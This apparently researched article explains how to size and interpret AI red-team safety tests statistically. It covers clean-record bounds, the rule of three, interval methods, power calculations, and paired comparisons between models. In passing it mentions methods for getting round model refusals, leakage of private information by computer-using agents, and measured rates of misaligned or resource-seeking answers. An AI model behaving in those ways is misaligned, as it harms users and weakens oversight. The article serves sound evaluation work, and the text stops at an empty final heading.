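# How many trials it takes to tell a safe AI model from a lucky one

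## Why a clean test record can be luck

AI developers usually run red-team tests on a new model before releasing it. People or programs try to make the model misbehave, for example by asking for help with a phishing scam under some pretext, and the testers count how often this works. The counts then go into safety reports as evidence that the model is fit for release. Many of these counts come from only a few dozen attempts, with a handful of failures or none, so they depend a good deal on luck.

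Suppose a company's current model fails 5% of red-team trials. The company trains a new model, runs 20 trials on it and sees no failures. The new model could still be no safer than the old one. A model that fails 5% of the time has a 95% chance of passing each trial, so its chance of passing all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

### What the testers count

A trial is one attempt to make the model misbehave. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model, decides whether each trial is a failure. The observed rate is the number of failures divided by the number of trials, here 0 out of 20. The true rate is the share of trials that would be failures if the same test went on forever, so it can't be observed directly. The baseline is what the tested model has to beat, which in this example is the old model's 5% failure rate. For now, we treat that rate as exactly known.

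Readers need both the number of failures and the number of trials to judge an observed failure rate, since 0 out of 20 and 0 out of 2,000 are both 0%. Developers often leave out one of these numbers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reviewed nine public safety disclosures and found only one yes-or-no harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator.

A model can respond to a harmful request without refusing or causing harm, so the failure rate isn't always what is left after refusals. Some tests do count every response other than a refusal as a failure. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) gives the rate at which the model answered queries that it should have refused. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) instead sorts responses into refusal, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and counts only unsafe compliance towards its harmful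 compliance rate. The middle category can be large. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), the model GPT-6-Luna had an attack success rate (the share of attacks judged to have produced a failure) of 2.7% on explicitly harmful requests, but explicitly refused only 46.0% of them. At least half of its responses were therefore neither refusals nor failures. DrugAgent, a scientific agent tested on the same requests, refused only 8.7% of the time and failed 1.3% of the time, so judging by refusal rates would wrongly suggest that it failed more often than GPT-6-Luna.

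Refusing harmless requests is also a fault, and the same arithmetic applies if each harmless request counts as a trial and each refusal as a failure. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports both kinds of count for its small model Claude Haiku 5.5. On election topics, the model responded safely to all 300 harmful requests and refused one of 300 legitimate ones (0.33%).

### The binomial model

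If every trial fails with the same probability p, regardless of how the other trials went, then the number of failures k in n trials follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

With p = 5% and n = 20, this gives a 36% chance of no failures, 38% of one and 19% of two, with the small remainder for three or more. Such a model fails once in 20 trials on average, but it is almost as likely to have a clean record as exactly one failure. The table gives the chance of a clean record for other cases.

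| True rate | 20 trials | 50 trials | 300 trials | 520 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 7.7% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| 1% | 82% | 61% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 95% | 74% | 59% |

By this calculation, a model with a true failure rate of 5% would be very unlikely to produce Haiku 5.5's 300 safe responses. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% could easily produce them, and one that fails once in 300 trials on average would do so 37% of the time, about the same probability as in the running example.

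The observed rate scatters around the true rate with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a model's true failure rate is 5%, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 4.9 percentage points at 20 trials, 3.1 points at 50 and 1.5 points at 200. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many trials. At 50 trials it is still more than half the true rate, so the same model could easily fail once (2%) or four times (8%).

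Testers don't know p, so they use the observed rate in its place. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this form of the formula for tests with many questions. It is badly wrong for short, clean records. With no failures, it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that 20 trials had measured the true rate exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this on a real benchmark of 20 questions, where some error bars had zero width and others extended outside the range from 0 to 100%. An upper bound on the true rate after a clean record requires a different calculation.

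Both assumptions behind the model are questionable. Trials aren't independent when they have something in common. xAI's test reached thousands of queries partly by translating its harmful queries into several languages. A model that refuses a query in English will probably refuse it in Spanish too, so the translations provide less information than the same number of unrelated queries would.

The assumption of a constant rate can hold even though some prompts are harder to resist than others, as long as each trial is a fresh random draw from the same pool. Suppose 5% of the prompts in a very large pool always break the model and the other 95% never do. Twenty prompts picked at random from that pool will miss all the dangerous ones 36% of the time, just as before. Miller also assumes random draws, treating the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions.

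In this extreme case, running the same 20 prompts again would give zero every time, but that result would apply only to those 20 prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance across the broader set of similar questions. Estimates of the second are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be included in the benchmark. Safety claims are nearly always about the broader set, so "true rate" here means the rate over new prompts of the same kind.

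The true rate also depends on how the model is tested. As Kaur points out, changing the attack procedure, the scoring rule or the sampling protocol changes the rate even when the model stays the same. If testers get better at attacking halfway through, or someone edits the model's standing instructions, the two halves of the record have different true rates, and pooling them obscures both.

### The same problem in baseball

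A batter with four hits in five attempts has a batting average of .800, but nobody would conclude that he is an .800 hitter. A good hitter's true average is more like .300, and a .300 hitter gets at least four hits in five attempts about 3% of the time, so it will happen now and then over a long season. *The Beginner's Guide to Sample Size*, from the baseball statistics site FanGraphs, gives the same example with ten attempts. A true .300 hitter might get three hits or six, and neither result should change anyone's mind about him. Analysts call the underlying ability "true talent", which FanGraphs' *Regression Towards the Mean* compares to a player's card in the dice game Strat-O-Matic. The card sets the odds and the dice determine each result. Even a run of 2 hits in 50 is no reason to bench the player, because the card hasn't changed. A real player's true talent isn't printed on a card,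 so it has to be estimated. The same is true of an AI model's true failure rate, and the sports methods for estimating true talent carry over to it.

### Four claims that need different evidence

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a team whose new method for getting round a model's refusals works 65% of the time, against 40% for an older method. Those percentages describe the attacks the team ran, so concluding that the new method is better requires an inference about attacks nobody has run yet. Likewise, "no failures in 20 trials" is a fact about those 20 trials, but people tend to misinterpret it by treating four different claims as one.

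The most modest claim to draw from a clean test record is that the model's true failure rate is below some limit. Twenty clean trials support "below 14%" at 95% confidence, but not "below 5%".

Showing that a new model fails less often than the baseline is the same as showing that its failure rate is below 5%, if the baseline's rate really is a fixed 5%. Usually, though, the baseline's rate is an estimate from a limited test, so luck affects both records. If two models both have a true failure rate of 5% and each gets 50 trials, the difference between their observed rates has a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the rates themselves. According to Kaur, 299 trials are enough to make a clean record less than 5% likely for a model with a true failure rate of 1%, but testers need about 3,679 trials on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a second model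 fails half as often.

*PresenceBench* (2026) tested language models with and without an orchestration policy, meant to adapt their replies to the user's state, and got an inconclusive result on safety. Human raters found 6 safety failures in 72 cases with the policy and 1 in 72 without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.6 percentage points in the policy's favour to 15.7 points against it. A standard test for small counts gives p = 0.116, meaning that luck alone would produce an imbalance at least this large about 12% of the time. *PresenceBench* therefore treats the result as a hypothesis to follow up.

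That doesn't clear the policy, because "not shown to be worse" is much weaker than "not worse by more than a margin", which is the third claim and often the one a developer needs when replacing one model with another. Someone prepared to accept up to 5 extra failures per 100 cases couldn't accept the policy on this evidence, since the interval reaches 15.7. Anthropic's counts of wrongly refused election requests support a tighter limit. Haiku 5.5 refused one of 300 and its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, refused none, a difference that Anthropic describes as within the margin of error. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the same kind of interval runs from about 1 point better to 1.9 points worse. This rules out a deterioration of more than two points, but not one of more than one point.

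Finally, a developer may claim that this model is the best of several, in which case the selection itself brings in luck. Suppose ten models all have a true failure rate of 5%, and each is run through 20 trials. There is a 99% chance that at least one comes out with a clean record, and that model would look safest only because it was lucky. Baseball statistics show how such a lead shrinks when performance is measured again. FanGraphs took the 98 batters who played enough in both halves of the 2019 season and compared their weighted on-base average, a measure that credits each way of reaching base by its value. The group averaged .345 in each half. The ten best batters in the first half averaged .405 in that half and .364 in the second, so they were still better than average but kept only about a third of their lead.

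### Two answers to "how many trials?"

Testers may want enough trials to rule out a baseline failure rate. If that rate is fixed at 5%, they need 59 trials without a failure. This is the smallest number for which a model no better than the baseline would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record.

The question may instead be how many trials it takes before a model's own record should count for more than what is already known about similar models. Baseball analysts mostly work on this version. To project a hitter's weighted on-base average, FanGraphs adds 450 turns at bat of league-average performance to the player's own results, so the projection for a player with 450 turns at bat is halfway between their own average and the league's. This number, the regression constant K, varies greatly depending on what is being measured. FanGraphs' *Sample Size* lists how long various statistics take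 to reach the same standard of consistency, including 60 turns at bat for strikeout rate and 910 at-bats for batting average.

The two answers can differ widely for the same model. Suppose similar models average a 5% failure rate and K is 100, an invented figure. The 20 clean trials then lower the new model's estimated failure rate from 5% to 4.2%. After 59 clean trials, testers can rule out the baseline at the usual standard, but the estimate is still 3.1%, and the model's own record carries only 37% of the weight in that estimate. The first answer depends on the baseline's rate and the confidence demanded. K depends on how much the true rates of similar models differ, which testers can't learn from one model, however many trials they run on it.

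## Bounding a failure rate when few or no failures are seen

Twenty trials without a failure support the claim "below 14%" at 95% confidence. That figure comes from asking which true rates would make a clean record surprising. A model with true rate p passes n independent trials with probability (1−p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the rate at which this probability is down to 5%:

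$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model has no failures in 20 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 13.9%. A model with a higher true rate would get through all 20 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time.

Taking logarithms of the equation gives n ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is usually credited to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, reports that medical writers had discussed it by 1975. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations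 without a death. They gave it for more than 30 cases. With fewer cases, the estimate is a little too high, which is safer than too low.

| Trials, no failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 59 | 4.95% | 5.08% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 2,995 | 0.09997% | 0.1002% |

A bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 300 safe responses to harmful election requests, which puts its true failure rate on such requests below 1%. A run with no failures on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, would give a bound of 0.57%. Kaur, who applies Hanley and Lippman-Hand's reasoning to red-team tests, concludes that if a harm is rare enough, no feasible number of trials without a failure is informative. These figures assume independent trials.

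The 0.05 in the equation can be replaced to get a different confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for early medical trials. At 99% confidence, 0.05 becomes 0.01 and the shortcut becomes 4.6/n. The equation then gives a bound of 20.6% after 20 clean trials, and ruling out a 5% failure rate takes 90 clean trials instead of 59.

### When a few trials fail

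With k failures, the upper bound is the true rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

One failure in 100 trials gives an upper bound of 4.7% on the failure rate, compared with 2.95% for 100 trials with no failures. About 63 trials with no failures would also give a bound of 4.7%, so the single failure raises the bound as much as discarding 37 of 100 clean trials would.

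To keep the bound below 5%, a tester needs 59 trials with no failures, 93 with one, 124 with two or 153 with three. To keep it below 1%, the tester needs 299 trials with no failures or 473 with one. The tester has to choose the number of trials beforehand. Someone who plans 59, sees a failure and carries on to 93 has given the model a second chance to pass, so the risk of wrongly passing it can exceed 5%.

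### Why the usual error bar fails

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the observed failure rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The formula calculates the standard error as if the observed rate were the true rate, and a process that never fails would have no variation. After zero failures, the interval therefore runs from 0 to 0, whether there were 20 trials or 20,000. One failure in 20 trials gives an interval with some width, but it starts at −4.6%, which is impossible for a failure rate.

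A 95% interval is supposed to contain the true failure rate in 95% of repeated tests, and the share in which it does is called its coverage. For a model that fails 5% of the time, the textbook interval from 20 trials has a coverage of only 64%, almost entirely because 36% of tests produce no failures, and their intervals all miss the true rate. With a true rate of 1% and 100 trials, coverage is 63%.

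Adding trials raises coverage, but unevenly. For a true rate of 0.5%, *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows coverage climbing slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then dropping to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because the top of the interval for one failure moves from just above 0.5% to just below it, so every test with exactly one failure now misses the true rate. Coverage recovers to 94.8% by 953 trials, then drops again at 954, when tests with exactly two failures also start to miss it.

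### Intervals that work for a clean record

The Clopper-Pearson interval is the two-sided version of the exact bound. It excludes a true failure rate if the chance of seeing at most the observed number of failures is below 2.5%, or if the chance of seeing at least that number is. For 0 failures in 50 trials, the lower end is 0 and the upper end solves (1−p)^50 = 0.025, which gives 7.1%. The one-sided bound is 5.8% because it allows the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. Both are "95%" limits, so a report should state which one it gives.

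Wilson's interval changes one thing in the textbook formula. For each candidate rate p, it uses the standard error that p itself would produce, and keeps p if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors. With no failures, the condition is

$$p \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le \frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

For 50 trials that is 3.84/53.84, or 7.1%.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believes about the true failure rate before the test. A convenient choice is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials. After *k* failures in *n* new trials, the distribution becomes Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all true rates as equally likely. After 50 trials with no failures, it becomes Beta(1, 51),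 and the middle 95% of that distribution runs from 0.05% to 7.0%. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 100%.

| Method, for 0 failures in 50 | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook plus-or-minus | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0 to 7.1% | 5.8% |
| Wilson | 0 to 7.1% | 5.1% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.05% to 7.0% | 5.7% |
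| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 0 to 4.9% | 3.8% |

Unlike the other bounds, the Bayesian bound lets someone who accepts the uniform prior say that there is a 95% probability that this model's true rate is below 5.7%. The Clopper-Pearson bound guarantees only that at most 5% of tests will give a bound below the true rate, whatever that rate is. Among tests with no failures, the share of bounds below the true rate could be higher or lower than 5%, depending on how many of the tested models are unsafe.

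### How the intervals perform in simulations

Bowyer and colleagues compared these methods on simulated tests. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and repeated the process five times. At 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results to see how much they vary, also fell short of 95%. If a model passes all 20 trials, every resample also contains 20 passes, so the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width.

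Even on small tests, Wilson's interval and the beta interval with a uniform prior contained the true rate about as often as their stated confidence level implies. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either for a single model and find Clopper-Pearson unnecessarily wide. They advise against the textbook interval for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, but deliberately don't give an exact cutoff.

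The average coverage of 92.5% overstates how well the textbook interval would do in most safety tests. The simulation draws true failure rates uniformly, so only about one simulated model in 20 has a rate below 5%, and the average mostly reflects middling rates, where the formula works fairly well. At a true rate of 1% and 100 trials, the textbook interval has 63% coverage, compared with 92% for both Wilson's interval and the uniform-prior interval and 98% for Clopper-Pearson.

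Bowyer and colleagues also checked what happens when the uniform prior is wrong, using true rates clustered around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, but this problem faded quickly with more data. They tested fixed rates too, the most extreme being 95% correct answers, or a 5% failure rate. They did not test the failure rates of 1% or less that many safety claims are about.

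### Which one to use

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials. For larger tests they prefer the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds about two failures and two passes to the results, then applies the textbook formula. They chose it because it is easy to remember and about as good as the other two at that size, though its upper limit for 0 failures in 50 trials is 8.5%. They call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" unless the user needs guaranteed coverage.

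The exact bound's guarantee is worth having when a safety claim rests on a clean record. Wilson's one-sided 95% upper bound for 0 failures in 50 trials is 5.1%, but a model with exactly that failure rate would have a clean record 7.2% of the time, so the risk of error is above the stated 5%. Good average coverage across many possible rates is of little use to a developer who is releasing one model with one low rate. Brown and colleagues note that the skew of the binomial distribution, which is strongest at low rates, affects one-sided limits more than two-sided ones. The exact one-sided bound is therefore the better choice for claiming that "the failure rate is below x", and Wilson's interval is a good default for describing an observed rate when there are at least a few failures. A Bayesian interval makes most sense when the tester has real prior information and is willing to publish it.

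### What the prior does when there are no failures

The usual priors all give nearly the same answer after dozens of failures. But when there are no failures, the data rule out high rates and do little to distinguish 1% from 0.01%, so that distinction depends largely on the prior. After 20 trials without a failure, the uniform prior gives an upper bound of 13.3% and the Jeffreys prior gives 9.0%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that a Beta(a, a) prior can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero if a is small enough. Statisticians call several of these priors "noninformative", but that label is hard to defend when the choice between them changes the bound this much.

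In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found that only two common noninformative priors, the uniform prior and one due to Zellner, agree with the rule of three. They take the results as support for the uniform prior. Brown and colleagues keep the Jeffreys prior, but because its upper limit at zero failures is too low, they replace that limit with the Clopper-Pearson limit. For 50 trials, this raises the upper limit from 4.9% to 7.1%.

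Winkler and colleagues object to all of these priors. A symmetric prior gives a 50% chance that the true rate is above 50%, which nobody would believe about a drug that has reached patients (or a model that refuses most harmful requests). They would rather base the prior on what the tester already knows. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the uniform prior because it lets the test results determine the error bars, and they warn that a subjective prior can be arbitrary.

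Winkler and colleagues use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The standard contrast agent used in radiology causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. The beta distribution that fits is Beta(0.042, 27.96), which lowers the upper bound to 0.11%.

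This prior nominally carries the weight of only 28 patients, but 28 more patients without a reaction would have lowered the exact bound only to 1.5%. The rest of the drop comes from the prior's small first parameter, 0.042, which concentrates the distribution near zero. Before any patients are observed, the prior gives about a two-thirds chance that the risk is below one in a million. Few people who agreed with the two stated beliefs would have agreed with that one. A developer could unintentionally produce a reassuring bound for an AI model in the same way, so anyone who reports a bound from an informative prior should also report the exact bound. A prior learned from other models' records is easier to defend because readers can check it.

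### A bound is not an estimate

The new contrast agent's bound of 1.8% is 12 times the old agent's known risk of 0.15% because so few patients were studied. The gap is no evidence that the new agent is more dangerous. An agent as risky as the old one would cause no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time. Bringing the bound below 0.15% would take 1,996 patients without a reaction.

Suppose an old AI model failed 2 of 200 trials and its successor failed 0 of 20. The upper bounds on their failure rates are 3.1% and 13.9%, so the successor looks worse even though it never failed. A ranking of models by upper bound would largely reflect how many trials each model was given.

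An upper bound is also a poor estimate of the rate. Drug regulators' guidance tells companies to use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects found only after the clinical trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make these side effects look more common than they are. The observed rate of zero is no better. After 20 clean trials, the average of the Bayesian distribution is 4.5% with the uniform prior and 2.4% with the Jeffreys prior, so the best single estimate depends on the prior, as the bound does.

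Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate of the failure rate can even make a danger look smaller. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%. If the rate is 0.023% and the disorder affects one baby in 250,000, the chance that she was ill is below 2%. Winkler and colleagues' own estimate of the false-positive rate, one in 14,000, raises that chance to 5.3%, because a positive result is stronger evidence of illness when false positives are rarer.

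*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining upper bounds exaggerates their pessimism. If a model passes all 100 trials in each of three categories of harm, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.95% for each category, and so is the average of the three bounds. But if all three true rates were that high, the chance of passing all 300 trials would be one in 8,000. Pooling the trials gives a bound of 1% on the average rate, though the bound for each category is still 2.95%.

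The rule of three bounds the true failure rate, but people sometimes misread it as a bound on the number of failures in the next test. After a long test with no failures, a uniform prior gives about a 50% chance of at least one failure in a second test of the same length, and a 6% chance of more than three. Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "rule of four" for the number of failures instead, since the chance of more than four is about 3%.

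## Testing whether a model differs from a baseline

If a baseline is known to fail exactly 5% of the time, 59 trials without a failure are enough to conclude that a new model fails less often. But a model that is only somewhat better will usually fail at least once in 59 trials. A model with a true failure rate of 2.5%, half the baseline's, has only a 22% chance of getting through all 59 without a failure (0.975^59). The other 78% of the time, the testers can't conclude that it is better.

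### Significance and power

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that the new model is no better than the baseline. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. If the baseline fails in 5% of trials, the p-value after 59 trials without a failure is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. Testers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below a significance level chosen beforehand, usually 5%. That level limits how often they will mistake a model that is no better than the baseline for a better one.

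Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when a difference of a stated size exists. The 59-trial test has 22% power if the new model's true rate is 2.5% and 94% power if it is 0.1%, so a power figure means little without the difference it refers to. Testers usually aim for 80% power.

Extending the test lowers its power if the testers still require zero failures, because a model with a 2.5% failure rate has only an 8% chance of passing 100 trials in a row. A longer test has to allow some failures. Allowing one failure in 93 trials keeps the significance level below 5% and raises the power to 32%, and allowing three in 153 raises it to 47%.

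To find the size that gives 80% power, testers can use the fact that observed rates follow a roughly normal distribution when there are many trials. A model with the baseline's rate p₀ has a 5% chance of an observed rate more than 1.645 standard deviations below p₀, so the testers put the pass mark there. A model with the lower rate p₁ has an 80% chance of an observed rate less than 0.84 standard deviations above p₁. The test has 80% power when these two points coincide, which happens at

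$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

For failure rates of 5% and 2.5%, this gives 384 trials. The exact binomial calculation gives a similar number. If testers run 386 trials and accept up to 12 failures, a model with a 5% failure rate passes 4.9% of the time and one with a 2.5% failure rate passes 83% of the time.

This one-sided test detects only an improvement. A two-sided test detects a difference in either direction and allows a 2.5% false-positive rate for each, so 1.96 replaces 1.645 and the requirement rises to 500 trials. The same formula can also be used to detect a deterioration. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) applies it to how often a safety judge changes its verdict. With a baseline of 5%, a two-sided test needs about 185 items to detect a rise to 10% and 477 to detect a rise to 8%.

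### When the baseline is measured too

The baseline's 5% usually comes from a test of the old model, so it has sampling error of its own. If each model gets n trials and p̄ is the average of the two true rates, the number needed per model is

$$n = \frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test and 1.96 for a two-sided one. The first square root uses p̄ for both models because, under the null hypothesis, they share one rate. For 5% against 2.5%, p̄ is 3.75% and the one-sided numerator is (0.442 + 0.226)², or 0.446. Dividing by 0.025² gives 714 trials per model, or 1,428 in all, compared with 384 for a fixed baseline.

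| True rates | Fixed baseline, one-sided | Measured baseline, one-sided (per model) | Measured baseline, two-sided (per model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 83 | 157 | 199 |
| 5% and 1% | 123 | 224 | 285 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 384 | 714 | 906 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 1,990 | 3,681 | 4,673 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 20,050 | 37,070 | 47,060 |

Detecting that a model fails half as often as the baseline takes about ten times as many trials if failures are ten times rarer. The sample sizes for comparing failure rates of 1% and 0.5% are close to those Kaur calculated.

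Trials already run on the old model can reduce the number needed for the new one. If the old model has 2,000 trials on record, a one-sided test of 5% against 2.5% needs about 460 trials of the new model. This works only if both models' trials used the same evaluation.

When the number of trials is fixed, testers can rearrange the formula to find the smallest difference they would have an 80% chance of detecting. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether AI agents that operate computers leak private information, reports this figure for each part of the study. The smallest detectable difference in leakage rates was 11.7 percentage points with 117 cases per group and 17.2 points with 50 cases. Both samples are far too small for comparing rates of rare failures. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asks whether a rise in a model's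 rate of misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% would be a real change. A two-sided test would need about 4,050 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

### Small counts and Fisher's exact test

The normal approximation is unreliable when there are only a few failures. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by fixing the total number of failures and counting the ways they could have been divided between the models.

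Suppose the old model fails 5 of 100 trials and the new model fails none of 100. If the models are equally safe, the five failures could have landed anywhere among the 200 trials. The chance that all five landed among the old model's trials is

$$\frac{100}{200}\cdot\frac{99}{199}\cdot\frac{98}{198}\cdot\frac{97}{197}\cdot\frac{96}{196} = 0.030$$

A two-sided test also counts the equally likely case in which all five failures belong to the new model, which gives p = 0.059. The result is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one, so testers should choose between them before seeing the data. Against a baseline known to be exactly 5%, the same 100 clean trials would give p = 0.006, because there would be no uncertainty in the old model's rate.

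If the new model fails once instead of never, the two-sided p-value rises to 0.21. If the new model never fails, the old one would have to fail six times for the two-sided p-value to fall below 0.05 (p = 0.029). Fisher's test also reproduces the p = 0.116 from the PresenceBench comparison.

None of these results is good evidence that the two models are equally safe. With 100 trials per model, by the two-proportion formula, a two-sided test has only about a 15% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5%. Fisher's test is stricter, so its chance is lower.

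### Giving both models the same prompts

Fisher's test treats the two sets of trials as independent. If both models get the same prompts, testers can compare them prompt by prompt, which removes some of the luck in the choice of prompts. McNemar's test does this for yes-or-no results.

Each prompt has one of four outcomes: both models pass, both fail, only the old model fails, or only the new model fails. The first two provide no evidence about which model fails more often, so McNemar's test uses only the last two, called discordant prompts. If the models have the same true failure rate, the model that fails on a discordant prompt is equally likely to be either one, like the result of a fair coin toss. If only the old model fails on b prompts and only the new model fails on c, the exact p-value is the chance that b + c tosses split at least as unevenly as b to c.

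Five discordant prompts that all favour the new model give a two-sided p-value of 2 × (½)^5, or 0.0625. Six give 0.031. A test with fewer than six discordant prompts therefore can't reach two-sided significance at the 5% level, however many prompts it has in total.

When there are more discordant prompts, many testers use an approximation, which *RefusalBench* (2026) applies to refusals of biology prompts by successive versions of Claude Opus:

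$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, switches from the exact test to an approximation at 25 discordant prompts.

*FutureBench* (2026) used 902 questions to measure how often models adopt a false answer supplied to them, and compared the Passage-first prompt format with a baseline. DeepSeek-V3 adopted the false answer only with Passage-first on 22 questions, and only with the baseline on 5. The overall rate was just 1.9 percentage points higher with Passage-first, but a split as uneven as 22 to 5 would be very unlikely in 27 fair coin tosses (p = 0.002). The other 875 questions don't affect the p-value because the result was the same with both formats.

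How much pairing helps depends on whether the two models fail on the same prompts. Suppose that on the same 100 prompts, the old model fails 10 and the new one fails 3. Fisher's test gives p = 0.082. If the old model also fails all three prompts that the new one fails, the discordant prompts split 7 to 0 and McNemar's test gives p = 0.016. If the models have no failures in common, the split is 10 to 3 and McNemar's test gives p = 0.092, slightly higher than Fisher's.

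### How many trials pairing saves

Miller recommended paired comparison for language model tests in 2024 and described it as a "free" reduction in variance. The variance of the difference between two models' scores is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The last term is zero for unrelated sets of prompts and positive when the same prompts are hard for both models. In a worked example with a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, Miller makes an arithmetic slip, putting the reduction in variance at one third, and calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. With equal variances, the formula gives a reduction of one half, and 727 questions are enough.

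Later measurements agree with the larger figure. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired variance is usually about the same as the variance of one model's score, which is half the unpaired variance. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, a difference between models that solve about half of the problems must reach 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and 8 points in a paired one. Pairing and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

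Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found larger savings when comparing models with compressed versions of themselves, which take up less memory. Across 1,707 comparisons, pairing reduced the number of questions needed to about a quarter. Depending on the benchmark, unpaired tests needed between 2.3 and 14.7 times as many questions as paired tests. A compressed model mostly gives the same answers as its original, so these savings are probably near the most that testers can expect.

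All these results come mainly from tests of coding, mathematics and knowledge, in which both success and failure are common. In a safety test with few failures, the saving depends on how many of them the models share. For 5% against 2.5% and a one-sided test with 80% power, the paired version of the formula gives these sizes:

| Share of the new model's failures that also break the old model | Prompts needed |
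|---|---|
| 5% (unrelated failures) | 716 |
| 50% | 493 |
| 100% | 246 |

When the model's failures are unrelated to the baseline's, a paired test needs almost exactly as many trials as an unpaired one, so pairing has no statistical disadvantage. But it requires results for each prompt, which developers often don't publish. Chandrahas couldn't run a paired test when reanalysing the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions, because only the totals were available. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of refusals by models that accept images, prints both discordant counts for every comparison, so any reader can recompute the p-value.

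Testers can check a paired comparison by running it on one model twice. Models usually generate answers with some randomness, so even an unchanged model will fail on different prompts in two runs. Kaplan ran this check on 40 model configurations, using questions about whether a model would seek more resources than its task needed. The two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

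### "No significant difference" does not mean "equally safe"

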